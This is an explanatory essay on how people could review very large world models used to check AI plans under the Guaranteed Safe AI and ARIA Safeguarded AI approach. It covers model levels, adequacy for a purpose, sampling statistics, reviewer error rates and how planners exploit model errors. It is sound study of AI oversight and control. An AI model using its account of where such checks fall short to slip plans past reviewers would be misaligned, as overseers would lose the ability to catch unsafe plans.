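# Human review of world models too large to inspect in full

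## What a world model is and why nobody can read all of it

A world model is a representation that predicts what will happen in the world if someone takes a given action. In artificial intelligence, a planner usually uses it to search over possible actions and choose a plan made up of those whose predicted results score best. Some researchers who want to make powerful AI systems safe have proposed that people check the world model, and that a machine then checks each plan against it. But a model good enough to be useful may hold billions of learned numbers, or millions of separate claims about cause and effect, which is more than any person or team can read.

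A phone app that picks driving routes is a simple planner. Its world model predicts how long each road will take at each hour. The planner compares many routes and chooses the one with the earliest predicted arrival, without driving any of them. All its traffic information comes from the model, so if the model has the wrong speed for one bridge, the app will keep sending cars over that bridge or away from it, and comparing more routes will not help.

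Suppose a haulage firm adds a rule that no route may take a lorry over a bridge too weak to bear it. That rule is a safety specification, a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) gives a more ambitious example. Under its rule, the probability that someone comes to harm under an AI controller but would have been unharmed if the controller had done nothing must stay below 1 in 10,000. Evaluating that rule requires a world model, because it compares two predicted futures, at most one of which will happen.

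The app's model could take either of two forms. A learned simulator is a world model inside a trained neural network, with no parts that anyone wrote for people to read. It predicts an arrival time from a departure time and route, and it contains only numbers (parameters), which training adjusted until the predictions fitted past journeys. An explicit model consists either of variables, causal links and probabilities or of program code, and a person can read it piece by piece. Each link is a claim that one variable directly affects another, and by how much. For example, one link could be that closing the river bridge raises traffic on the ring road by 30%.

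### Why people would review the model and leave the plans to a machine

One reason to review a world model carefully is that a planner may produce thousands of plans a day from that single model, and the review applies to all of them.

The more important reason is that people may be unable to judge the plans at all. For example, the rules of the board game Go fit on a page and are a complete world model of the game, since they determine what position follows from any move. Yet the best Go programs play moves that no human fully understands. David Dalrymple, the computer scientist behind much of this line of work, made the same point about science and engineering in a July 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*. In his view, the best scientific theories are simple, while the best engineering designs, such as a graphics chip with billions of components, are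 too complex for anyone to understand. If that is right, people should spend their effort on the science and let a machine check that the design follows from it.

The machine's check provides a proof relative to the model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) illustrates how much the guarantee then depends on the model being right. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a plan that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, and a better proof does not reduce ε. If ε is one in a thousand, that minimum is about 90% over 100 steps and about 37% over 1,000.

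### From the Open Agency Architecture to Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, who also writes as davidad, sketched the first version of the proposal in 2022 in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. It separates jobs that a single neural network might otherwise do. One part of the system learns a world model from scientific data, while people state what they want. Another part uses that model to plan, and a third acts in real time. MuZero, a game-playing program from the company DeepMind, already separated its model from its planning, but its builders did not train the model to be understandable to people. Dalrymple wants a model that "a collection of humans" fully understands, in the way people understand existing science, so no single person would have to understand all of it.

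In this design, AI services would write the model and people would review their work, much as programmers review one another's code changes. A version-control system would record each edit, who had reviewed it, and where reviewers deferred to each other or agreed to disagree. To expose mistakes, some of the AI services would generate scenarios that the model permits but that people would find very surprising.

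One worry is that people cope badly with formal texts even a few hundred lines long. In reply, davidad cites Google's codebase, which he says runs to several billion lines, each reviewed by at least three people. This seems to me limited comfort at best. Google's engineers reviewed that code one change at a time over many years, and it still has bugs. They could also run the code to find out whether it worked, whereas a false claim about how an epidemic spreads does not make a program crash.

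A deeper objection is that a useful neural network will always be larger than anyone's understanding of it. davidad accepts this, and answers that everything the system has learned should have to pass through human understanding before it can have large effects on the world. Whatever does not fit gets thrown away. davidad thinks enough would survive this for world models, though not for the policies that choose actions. That is a crux for the whole approach, and nobody has shown it for a model of anything like the intended scope. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both interpretable and highly accurate, and many of the outcomes people care about run through human behaviour. (Their suggestion is to let such a model allow for a whole range of behaviours, which is one kind of cautious modelling.)

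*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, from May 2024, turned the sketch into a general framework. Its seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. A system counts as "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee based on a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier, a program that establishes that the system meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee can be a formal proof or a bound on the probability of a violation. The world model can leave out parts of the world, but it has to cover every potential future effect that bears on the specification, which is very demanding for a system that acts in an open environment.

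### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of obtaining a world model by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

| Level | What serves as the world model | What people would have to examine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the design | No model to examine |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Its predictions, since its workings are opaque |
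| 2 | A machine-learned system that generates probabilistic causal models | Whether it gives enough credence to particular models that people have made, such as those in the scientific literature |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, perhaps written with the help of machine learning | Everything: human domain experts audit the models in full |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws | The laws, and the system that checked the proof |
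| 5 | None. The specification has to hold in every possible world | The specification |

Level 1 is a learned simulator, and level 3 is an explicit model that experts have read from end to end, so reading a sample is not enough. The paper says a model that an AI system writes as readable code could be level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how far people audit it. The same file might therefore move up a level only because more people had read it.

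Engineers can write adequate models by hand when they know or control a system's surroundings, as they have for aircraft controllers. For a system that deals with human users, the world economy or a sensitive ecosystem, Dalrymple and colleagues concede that writing the model by hand may be impossible and that a machine would have to produce it. One system can also combine a rigorous model of its own sensors with a much weaker model of the society around it. The weaker parts are likely to be large and hard to review.

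Some critics doubt that anyone could build an accurate enough world model, because the world is so complicated. The authors reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. Both replies seem fair. The authors also argue that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably must predict the world well, so accurate models must be possible. This argument shows at most that some accurate model can exist. The dangerous system's model might be a level 1 simulator, and its existence would be no evidence that people could have a readable model of the same quality.

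### What ARIA changed

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds speculative research, has put £59 million behind a programme to build this. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, described a "gatekeeper" workflow in the 2024 thesis. AI models would draft changes to a mathematical model of the environment, using scientific papers, data and conversations with experts, and humans would audit every change. Another AI model would then search for a proof that the probability of an unsafe course of events stays below a set limit for every starting condition in some plausible family. Nobody would deploy the system until a trusted program had checked the proof. Because the proof certificate depends on the mathematical models, Dalrymple wrote that they "must be audited by teams of humans".

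ARIA soon sought people to build the tools for that audit. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (February 2025), a call for proposals, offered a total of £14.2 million for the programme's software backend and human interfaces. The interfaces were meant to help experts audit, review and edit models, look over sample predictions, and compare incoming observations with the model while a system runs.

ARIA then changed the plan. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than expected. General models would probably soon have many of the abilities of specialised AI trained for the workflow, so paying a dedicated team to train it no longer looked worthwhile. ARIA stopped selecting that team shortly before applications closed.

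Nora Ammann later took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI*, version 2.0 (May 2026), that international agreement to run powerful AI only behind gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The agency has cancelled the machine-learning area and moved the £18 million meant for it into tools. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page adds that events had disproved the hypothesis that developers might keep high-risk AI from open release. Dalrymple said in July 2026 that China's attempt to build its own advanced chipmaking machines is credible enough to rule out a deal in which everyone slows down.

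None of this made human review less important to the programme. AI agents can now write proofs in bulk and a small trusted program can check them, so mistakes inside a proof are becoming a minor concern. People still need to check whether the specification states the right requirements and whether the assumptions are true. In Ammann's words, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The new tools should help people audit both by finding edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

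Cybersecurity is a relatively easy place to start because a model of a piece of software can stay close to the software's own code. There is also a good precedent in a project of the US defence research agency DARPA, where formally verified components withstood sustained attack by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Ammann is more cautious about epidemiology, climate and the economy, and suggests that the aim of verification may have to shift from correctness to consistency. That would be a large concession, because a consistent model can still misrepresent the situation.

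In the 2024 thesis, humans were to review every change. The 2026 thesis instead proposes tools that direct human attention "to where it's most needed", so that a small team can oversee a much larger fleet of AI agents.

### The arithmetic

A learned simulator with ten billion parameters is modest in size for a neural network. A person who looked at one parameter every second, without stopping, would need about 317 years to see them all.

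Reading an explicit model with ten million links at one minute per link would take about 167,000 hours, or 83 working years of 2,000 hours each. A thousand reviewers could finish in about a month. But a minute is only long enough to read a claim about cause and effect, and perhaps to notice that it is absurd. Checking its strength against the evidence could easily take an expert a day, and at eight hours per link the same model would take 40,000 working years.

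Dalrymple's expectations are similar. In the July 2026 interview he imagined many thousands or hundreds of thousands of scientists, with AI assistance, auditing a formal version of humanity's scientific understanding of the Earth. He didn't say how long the audit would take or how many claims it would cover, so the agreement is only rough.

These figures treat each link separately. Ten million links form about 50 trillion pairs, and reviewing each pair for a minute would take over 400 million working years. Nobody would attempt this, because the links in most pairs have little to do with each other, but effects do combine even in a sparse model. A variable with ten yes-or-no causes has 1,024 possible combinations of them, and someone who has approved the ten links one by one may not know what the model predicts for most of those combinations.

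Reviewers can read a fraction of the model, but a fixed amount of checking provides less evidence about the whole as the model grows. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) reports that partial audits are least informative when an object is mostly right and has a few hidden errors. A good world model would hopefully fit that description.

Another AI system could read ten million links quickly and would probably find real mistakes. But a person who accepts its report without checking the world model is trusting that system instead of the world model. davidad warned in 2022 that reading a language model's output cannot replace understanding the formal text itself. AI systems have improved enormously since then, but Ammann still lists how much they can help reviewers as an open question, because it depends on how reliable and well aligned they are.

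Dalrymple is optimistic mainly because the true description of the world should be short. Science has done well for centuries by preferring simple theories, and it already covers the scales that matter for infrastructure. This argument is persuasive for general laws but much less so for particular facts. The equations of fluid flow fit on one line, but no law of nature determines which factory supplies which hospital, or what a manager does when a shipment is late. An ARIA-funded team that models pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 people who work in them. Most of the ten million links in a practical model would probably be particular facts like these, which a reviewer could not derive from a short theory.

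### Why a parameter is harder to review than a link

A world model is hard to review both because it is large and because the value of a parameter is not a claim about anything. A reader can disagree with the claim that closing the river bridge raises ring-road traffic by 30%, ask a traffic engineer about it, or look up what happened the last time the bridge closed. The reader can do none of this after learning that a certain parameter equals 0.0173.

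In many neural networks, a reviewer cannot approve or reject a single parameter, because it has no right value by itself. Neural networks consist of units, each of which adds up its weighted inputs and passes on a result. In a very common type, the unit passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. If you double every parameter that feeds into such a unit (including its constant term) and halve every parameter that carries its output onward, all the network's predictions stay exactly the same. Doing this to every such unit gives a network with quite different parameters and identical behaviour. By contrast, changing the 30% in the traffic link to 60%, with everything else fixed, changes the model's prediction to one that a road survey could refute.

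More staff would therefore help in reviewing the explicit model but would be almost no help with the learned model's parameters. A reviewer of a learned simulator has to examine something larger than a parameter, either the simulator's predictions or patterns across many of its units that may correspond to things in the world.

An explicit model can still use neural networks that nobody has read. Dalrymple's example is the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. They are short but very hard to solve. If a neural network proposes a solution, however, a program can measure how far it is from satisfying them. People then need to understand the equations and trust the program. This works because the equations are an explicit statement to check the network's solution against. Nobody has written such a statement for much of what a planner would need to predict about people and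 institutions.

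## What a review has to establish

A world model can be good in several ways, and evidence that it is good in one way may be weak evidence of the others. It has mechanical validity if it runs and is internally consistent. For instance, the probabilities of an action's possible results must add up to one. It has predictive accuracy if its predictions match what people observe. It is faithful if its representation of the situation its builders had in mind is close enough for its use. It is adequate for a stated use if people who use it that way are very likely to achieve their purpose.

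A program can check a model's mechanical validity in seconds. Adequacy is much harder to check, but people need the model to be adequate before they let a planner act on it.

### A bridge model that runs and still fails

Suppose the haulage firm's model of the river bridge consists of one rule: the bridge fails if a lorry weighing more than 30 tonnes drives onto it, and otherwise holds. In reality the bridge fails if the total load on it exceeds 30 tonnes.

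The model is mechanically valid, since it gives exactly one answer for every lorry. Its predictive record is also perfect. The firm's lorries weigh 18 tonnes each, and the bridge has held, as predicted, for all 50,000 that have crossed one at a time. A model in which no bridge ever fails would have the same record. But the model isn't faithful, because it ignores that the weights of two lorries on the bridge together add up.

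Whether this mistake matters depends on how the model is used. If a dispatcher always leaves ten minutes between lorries, the model is adequate. But if the firm installs a planner that looks for the earliest deliveries, the planner might send two lorries in convoy. The same model would predict that the bridge will hold, so the plan would pass the safety specification, and the bridge would collapse under 36 tonnes.

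Planners are especially prone to this problem, since a plan can rank highest because the model is wrong about it.

### How often a valid model is also faithful

Language models can now write explicit world models from plain-English descriptions, so researchers can count how many of the valid ones are faithful. Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, wrote 44 scenarios: ten toy environments, nine games, eleven open-ended situations (such as those involving scarce resources or limits on authority) and fourteen cases where local custom matters. They used the toy environments to test their scoring. For the other 34 scenarios, five language models produced the 410 world models in the main results.

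Each world model was a partially observable stochastic game, which specifies the players, the possible states, the actions open to each player, the probability that those actions lead from one state to another, and what each player then observes.

The researchers checked the model in three ways. They used a mechanical audit to test whether the model ran and whether its states, probabilities and endings were consistent. They compared its structure with a reference to measure how well the states and transitions agreed. They also used a semantic checklist to look for content the scenario required and for assumptions the scenario did not support.

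The researchers had written complete reference models for the games. Each language model attempted each game three times, producing 135 world models. Of these, 134 passed the mechanical audit, but only 28 matched the reference exactly.

The structural score was F1, which combines two fractions. Coverage, c, is the share of the reference's structure that the generated model reproduces. Precision, p, is the share of the generated model's structure that the reference supports. F1 = 2cp/(c + p), which is 1 for a perfect match and low if either fraction is low. For example, if a reference has ten transitions and a generated model contains nine of them plus 81 others, coverage is 0.9, precision is 0.1 and F1 is 0.18. Among the 134 valid game models, the mean F1 was 0.366 and the median was 0.178.

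| Scenarios | Passed the mechanical audit | Mean F1 | Main structural error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 134 of 135 | 0.366 | Additions, for all five language models |
| Open-ended situations | 104 of 135 | 0.432 | Omissions, for four of the five |
| Cultural cases | 125 of 140 | 0.553 | Additions, for all five |

(For the last two rows the references were lists of expected features, so those F1 scores are not comparable with the score for games.)

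In the games, precision was lower than coverage for every language model, so additions were the larger problem. In one game, the reference had two levels of bid and the instructions ruled out inventing others. Claude Opus 5 wrote a world model with four levels and 101 states, which changes how the players could coordinate. In the open-ended situations, omissions were mostly the larger problem. Four of the language models had precision between 0.77 and 0.86 but coverage of only 0.21 to 0.38, so most of what they wrote belonged in the world model, but they left out much of what it needed. Claude Opus 5 was the exception, with high coverage and many additions.

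The figure of 0.366 is not the share of these models that is correct. A looser method, which compares the two models' collections of features, gave the five language models average F1 scores between 0.52 and 0.82 on the same games. Their coverage by this method was 78% to 94%, which suggests that most of the right pieces were present but connected differently. The stricter method also penalises harmless differences, such as splitting one state into two. Even among the hand-written toy models, three of the ten scored between 0.68 and 0.78, which Djaffal and colleagues attribute to the level of detail. They also think that several reasonable models exist for some of the games, because all five language models diverged from the same references.

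The comparison also stops after three transitions. The language models wrote the game models with their reasoning switched off, so the results may understate what they can do. The researchers wrote the semantic checklist, and a program applied it. All 135 game models passed, including the one with the forbidden bids, so it was not a very demanding test. Human annotators are due to mark which features each scenario requires, allows or rules out, but they have not started. Nobody ran a planner on the generated models, so we know that many of the 134 valid models differ from what the researchers had in mind, but not how many would have led a planner to a bad decision.

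One finding doesn't depend on the reference models. In a cultural case, a robot in a personnel department receives an anonymous complaint about a manager, with no evidence. Djaffal and colleagues changed only the place named in the description. When the description named India, Llama 3.3 wrote a model with 8 states in which the robot could get from analysing evidence to taking action in two steps. When it named the United States and a Native American setting, Llama wrote a chain of 16 states. Local law or custom may justify some of the difference. Both models can be internally consistent, so a reviewer would have to ask someone who knows how complaints are handled in both places to find out whether it does.

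### Why a good record of predictions is not enough

Comparing a model's predictions with observations is a stronger check than running the model, but it also falls short. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) made the classic case for this in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, using mainly models of groundwater and of a proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The US Department of Energy defined validation as finding that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world", and Oreskes and her co-authors replied that nobody can establish this.

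People can prove a statement true only in a closed system, such as mathematics, where they have fixed the meaning of every part. A groundwater model relies on incomplete measurements of rock and on assumptions to fill the gaps. Even if its predictions match the observations, it might contain two errors that cancel out, or a different model might match equally well. Oreskes and colleagues would call a model "valid" only in the sense that it is internally consistent and has no detectable flaws, which is close to mechanical validity.

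Holding back some of the data to test a model often helps less than hoped. Modellers adjust the model until it fits the first part of the data, then test it on the second part. According to Oreskes and colleagues, the fit to the second part is typically poor, so the modellers adjust the model again, and they have then used the second part for fitting too.

They also cite a review of five studies that compared earlier forecasts with what happened. None of the models had predicted the future accurately, usually because the modellers had misunderstood the system or failed to foresee a change in it. Five studies is a small sample, but the second reason should worry anyone who runs a planner, because a planner's own actions change the system, as when the planner sent two lorries at once over the bridge, which had never carried two together before.

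A review has to establish as much confidence in a model as the particular decision needs. Oreskes and colleagues conclude that models are mainly useful for guiding further study, which seems too pessimistic. Their argument rules out certainty, but people routinely act without it, and they accept in the same paper that a model is more likely to be sound when it matches more observations of more varied kinds.

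### Adequacy for a purpose

The philosopher Wendy Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, argues that evaluators should test whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose, rather than whether it is true. Scientists usually know from the outset that a model is false in some respects, because they simplified it on purpose, so there is little point in trying to confirm that it is true.

Parker defines two kinds of adequacy. A model is adequate in a single instance if using it on that occasion achieves the purpose. It is adequate for a type of use if certain kinds of people, using it in a certain way and in certain circumstances, are very likely to achieve the purpose. A planner consults its world model repeatedly, so the model needs the second kind of adequacy. Parker's example is a model of storm surges, the rise in sea level that comes with a hurricane. Forecasters want to know whether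 the water at particular places will pass a danger level within 48 hours. The model can be wrong about the exact height and still be adequate if it correctly predicts whether the water will pass that level.

On this view, a model's adequacy depends on the user, the method and the circumstances, as well as on how well the model fits the world. When a planner uses the model, the planner's search is part of the method. A firm can therefore make an adequate model inadequate by installing a better planner that evaluates plans the old one never reached.

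Climate scientists already judge models by their fitness for a particular purpose. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how they gave less weight or none to some models in CMIP6, an international comparison of climate models, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables.

When the stakes are high, it is hard to gather evidence that a model is adequate. The most direct test is to try the model in a sample of real uses, but reviewers need to judge a model of nuclear fallout before a reactor leaks. Scientists can test it on other materials in other places, although success over flat ground is weak evidence that it will work for a reactor among hills.

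Parker describes how a Dutch team evaluated a model for comparing water policies in the Rhine delta up to 2100. The team checked whether the model put past lake levels on the right side of the thresholds at which serious damage begins, and whether altering the dikes in the model reduced flood damage by amounts that experts found plausible. After the model passed a series of such checks, they judged it adequate, but they did not explain why those checks were enough. Reviewers of a much larger world model will face the same problem, and it is not obvious how they should combine thousands of small findings. They can't simply count errors, because two errors may cancel out, and correcting only one would then make the predictions worse.

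The idea of adequacy can also be abused. Oreskes and colleagues noticed that in the planning for Yucca Mountain, "adequate" meant good enough to show compliance with federal regulations, which leaves open whether the regulations were adequate. Similarly, a world model can be adequate for checking plans against a safety specification that permits terrible outcomes, and reviewing the model does not fix the specification.

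Another difficulty is that the people who make something may not be the people who use it. In *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, Wallis (2026) argues from a case in microbiome research that this separation can make adequacy for purpose a poor test of processed data. World models seem vulnerable to the same problem, since part of their appeal is that one review can serve thousands of plans. Reviewers would at least have to record the kinds of plan, planner and circumstances they had in mind, and someone would have to notice when a new use fell outside them.

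### Does a proof only move the problem?

Some critics think all this shows that the whole approach is misconceived. In 2024 Andrew Dickson argued that proofs about AI systems in the physical world will apply at best to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations of it" (quoted in Ammann, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*). His example is the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers had proved that its software would run as designed, but not that the spacecraft would land safely, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the software.

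Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing software, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a developer who proves a system safe according to a world model still has to convince everyone that the model matches the world well enough. In his words, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". He would rather people did threat modelling directly, which means listing what could go wrong and explaining why each thing would or would not be a problem.

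The critics are right about what a proof shows, and the framework's proponents do not dispute it. They reply that every safety strategy rests on assumptions, and that a world model makes those assumptions explicit. This is a good reply to the proposed alternative, threat modelling. Someone who explains why a threat would not be a problem is making claims about cause and effect, so threat modelling also relies on a world model, usually an informal one spread across several people's heads.

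An assumption that has been written down can still be false, and people may trust it more than they should once it has a formal proof attached. Threat modelling also has the practical advantage of starting from the harms, which directs attention to the parts of the world that could cause them. The two approaches seem more compatible than advocates of either suggest, because a list of threats is a good guide to what the world model has to get right.

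Reviewing a world model instead of a machine's plans is worthwhile only if the model's claims about how the world works are easier for people to check. If they turn out to be just as hard to check, the critics are right. The answer could easily be different for a power grid than for a national economy.

Martinez Suñe replied to Dickson that the framework does not promise a failure rate of zero, because the specification can contain probabilities. This corrects a misreading but does not answer the main objection. If a model is wrong about a harm, a proof that the harm's probability is below 1% according to that model does not guarantee that the real probability is below 1%.

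Narrow questions need only narrow models. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, the right level of detail depends on the specification and on where people will use the system. Ammann adds that a model's predictions can be true without being exact. If a plan is safe whenever a temperature stays below 50 degrees, the model only has to predict correctly that it will stay below 50. Reviewers would still have to check that prediction, but it is much easier to check than an exact forecast.

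Dickson claimed that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating an entire human body. Ammann answers that a guarantee against infection needs far less. The method would pair each protein that the virus codes for with each protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether the pair could let the virus into the cell. This involves a patch of membrane only 100 nanometres in radius. The method would err on the side of safety by wrongly rejecting some useful gene therapies. Ammann concedes that it is beyond current abilities.

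This answer rebuts the claim that only a whole-body simulation would be enough, but it does so by testing for human infection instead of harm. A virus that destroys wheat would pass the test, and so would a stretch of DNA that codes for a poison. Checking proteins in pairs might also miss viruses that enter cells through several proteins acting together. A narrow model can therefore support a narrow guarantee, but someone still has to show that the narrow question covers the harms people fear.

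Human behaviour is harder to model. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would build a model of human psychology that safely covers everything people might do. Ammann thinks the approach suits subjects with solid science behind them, but not chatbots or problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Ammann includes supply chains among the suitable subjects, which is debatable, since a medicine shortage may well depend on what a few managers do.

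### The standard

A review should judge a planner's world model by how well it serves the decision whether to let a plan go ahead. Requiring the model to be true everywhere would be hopeless, and a high score for overall accuracy is the wrong requirement. Weil (1983), in *What is an Adequate Model?*, contrasted two ways to judge a simulation. Classical statistics measures how closely the simulation tracks historical data, regardless of its intended use. Decision theory values information by the difference it makes to a decision.

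The standard from here on is therefore that the model may contain errors, but they must not make an unacceptable plan look acceptable. More exactly, if a plan that the planner might propose in the circumstances the reviewers have approved meets the safety specification according to the model, it must also meet it in reality.

Suppose the specification limits the probability of harm to 1 in 10,000, and the model's estimate for some plan is 1 in 50,000. If the true figure is 1 in 20,000, the model is wrong by a factor of 2.5, but the plan is still acceptable. If the true figure is 1 in 5,000, the error lets through a plan that people should have stopped. For the reasons Oreskes and colleagues gave, reviewers can't prove that this never happens, but they can look for evidence about it and concentrate on the errors that could cause it.

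Additions to the model can cause this problem as easily as omissions. If the firm's model includes an automatic barrier that keeps convoys off the bridge, but no such barrier exists, the planner will send the convoy.

The standard deliberately allows errors on the side of caution. If the firm's model predicted that the bridge would fail at a total load of 25 tonnes instead of the true 30, it would be inaccurate but still meet the standard, even though it would rule out some safe lorry crossings. A model that predicted disaster from every plan would also meet the standard, but it would be useless. For a planner to be useful, its model must also allow enough good plans, which is harder the more cautious the model is.

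## Spot checks and what a random sample can show

The easiest way to review a model with ten million links is to check a few thousand of them, chosen at random. A clean sample is good evidence about the average link but much weaker evidence that the model is fit for a planner to use, because reviewers overlook errors and a planner's search tends to find the errors that a random sample misses.

### The rule of three

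Suppose a fraction p of the links are wrong, and reviewers check n links at random and always recognise a wrong one. Each check has a 1 − p chance of being clean, so all n are clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest error rate still reasonably compatible with a clean sample is the p that makes this probability 5%. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so after n clean checks the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

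If reviewers check 3,000 randomly chosen links and find no errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is about 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one such sample in twenty would be free of errors. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.1%, because that probability also depends on how good the model was likely to be before anyone looked. At an error rate of 0.1%, a model with ten million links would contain 10,000 errors. At eight hours per link, the 3,000 checks would take one person 12 working years.

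If the reviewers find one error in their sample, the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, or nearly 16,000 errors. If they find two, it rises to about 6.3/n, or about 21,000 errors.

The bound on the rate hardly depends on the size of the model, which is what makes sampling so economical. But the number of errors that a given rate allows grows with the model, and a single error can be enough to cause a disaster. If k links are wrong, a sample that contains a fraction f of all the links misses every one of them with probability of about (1 − f)ᵏ. For ten million links this gives:

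| Wrong links in the model | Links to check for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 3,000 |
| 1,000 | About 30,000 |
| 100 | About 295,000 |
| 10 | About 2.6 million |
| 1 | 9.5 million |

As the last row shows, a random sample has to include 95% of the links to have a 95% chance of including one particular link.

Spot checks are much better at rejecting a bad model than at approving a good one. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, collected 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people built spreadsheets alone, and on average 3.9% of the cells were wrong. If a world model had that error rate, a reviewer who checked 100 randomly chosen items and never missed an error would find no errors only about 2% of the time. A small random sample is therefore a sensible first step in any review, since it can save people from spending years on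 a model they should send back.

The rule also assumes that each check is a separate random draw. Reviewers will be tempted to check neighbouring links instead, because reading 100 of them is quicker than learning 100 unrelated subjects. Suppose they pick 30 files at random and read 100 links in each. If errors tend to fill a whole file, perhaps because an AI system misread the one source behind it, the reviewers have made only about 30 independent checks, and the bound is closer to 10% than to 0.1%.

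In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) found no errors in 178 claims from an AI code reviewer, which suggests an upper bound of about 2% on the error rate. But all the tests used the same eight cases, and Kwon declined to call the figure a bound because that would assume independent trials and complete checking.

A learned simulator has no links to sample, so reviewers would sample its predictions, which Dalrymple's programme called "spot/sense-checking". The rule of three applies here too, but only to situations like the ones they sampled. For example, 3,000 good predictions of ordinary weekday traffic are almost no evidence that the simulator can predict traffic during a flood.

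### Reviewers who miss errors

The calculation so far assumes that reviewers recognise every wrong link they look at. If they notice only a share q of the errors in front of them, each check finds an error with probability qp instead of p, and the upper bound on p rises from about 3/n to about 3/(qn). With q at 60%, the bound after 3,000 clean checks is about 16,700 errors instead of 10,000.

That loss is fairly small, but it is worse for anyone looking for one particular error. A reviewer who reads all ten million links and notices 60% of errors has only a 60% chance of catching it.

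Spreadsheets are similar to explicit models in that each formula specifies how one quantity depends on others, and they are probably the best-studied example. Panko reports that people inspecting spreadsheets found 60% of the errors on average, across nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants in total. People working alone to inspect software code have found only 20% to 40% of the errors.

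Results vary a lot around the average. In one experiment that Panko describes, experienced developers inspected a spreadsheet with 14 errors. Three of the errors were each caught by fewer than 10% of the developers, and even the simplest was caught by fewer than 60%. Nobody found all 14. In another study, experience with spreadsheets made people faster but no better at finding errors.

This makes an average value of q misleading. Suppose errors come in several kinds, with rates p₁, p₂ and so on, and reviewers notice shares q₁, q₂ and so on of them. A clean sample of n links then puts a bound of 3/n only on the sum q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + …. If reviewers notice one kind of error only 5% of the time, 3,000 clean checks are compatible with up to 200,000 errors of that kind in ten million links. If they never notice it, the sample puts no bound on how common it is.

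Adding reviewers helps, but less than one might expect, because people tend to miss the same errors. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008) cites a 1999 experiment in which individuals found 63% of the errors in a spreadsheet and groups of three found 83%. If the three had missed errors independently, they would have found 1 − 0.37³, or 95%.

Reviewers also gain little from meeting. *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008) used the results of students who had worked separately to calculate what share of the errors every possible group of three would have found between them. The average was 81%, close to the figure for groups that actually met. Those groups' whole gain had also come from pooling what each member found. The students in the 1999 experiment needed about 45 minutes to check about 20 different formulas, and they did worse on the longer ones.

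Results for program code are similar. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 problems in twelve short programs and analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers. The median unaided review found 50% of the planted problems. The programs were self-contained and needed no specialist knowledge, so a link about disease transmission or port capacity would often be harder to judge.

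Believing that a machine wrote something might affect how carefully people review it. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code, some of it labelled as written by an AI system. The participants looked at the labelled code for longer, by up to 60% for the more complex parts, but scanned it no more thoroughly. People had written all of the code, and the study did not score how many faults the participants found. Neither experiment therefore measured q for code that an AI system really wrote, let alone for an AI-written world model.

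A review team could measure its own q by planting errors in the model and counting how many its reviewers find. This is worth doing, but it may overestimate q. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), language models recognised severe flaws that researchers had inserted into 100 good research proposals, but were too lenient about subtler flaws that arose naturally. Human reviewers could easily have the same weakness.

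### A planner does not choose at random

Suppose the haulage firm's model predicts journey times with errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of ten minutes. Reviewers who check random routes will correctly report that the model has no bias. But the planner picks the route with the earliest predicted arrival, and a route is more likely to be picked if the model has underestimated its journey time.

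*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this happens in general. If people take unbiased estimates at face value and choose the option with the highest estimate, they should expect it to turn out worse than estimated.

If all the plans are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the winner's average overestimate is the expected maximum of N draws from a normal distribution, where N is the number of plans. It grows slowly as the planner compares more plans, from 0.85 standard deviations for three to about 3.2 for 1,000 and about 4.9 for a million. The firm's chosen lorry would arrive 32 minutes late on average if the planner had compared 1,000 routes, and 49 minutes late if it had compared a million.

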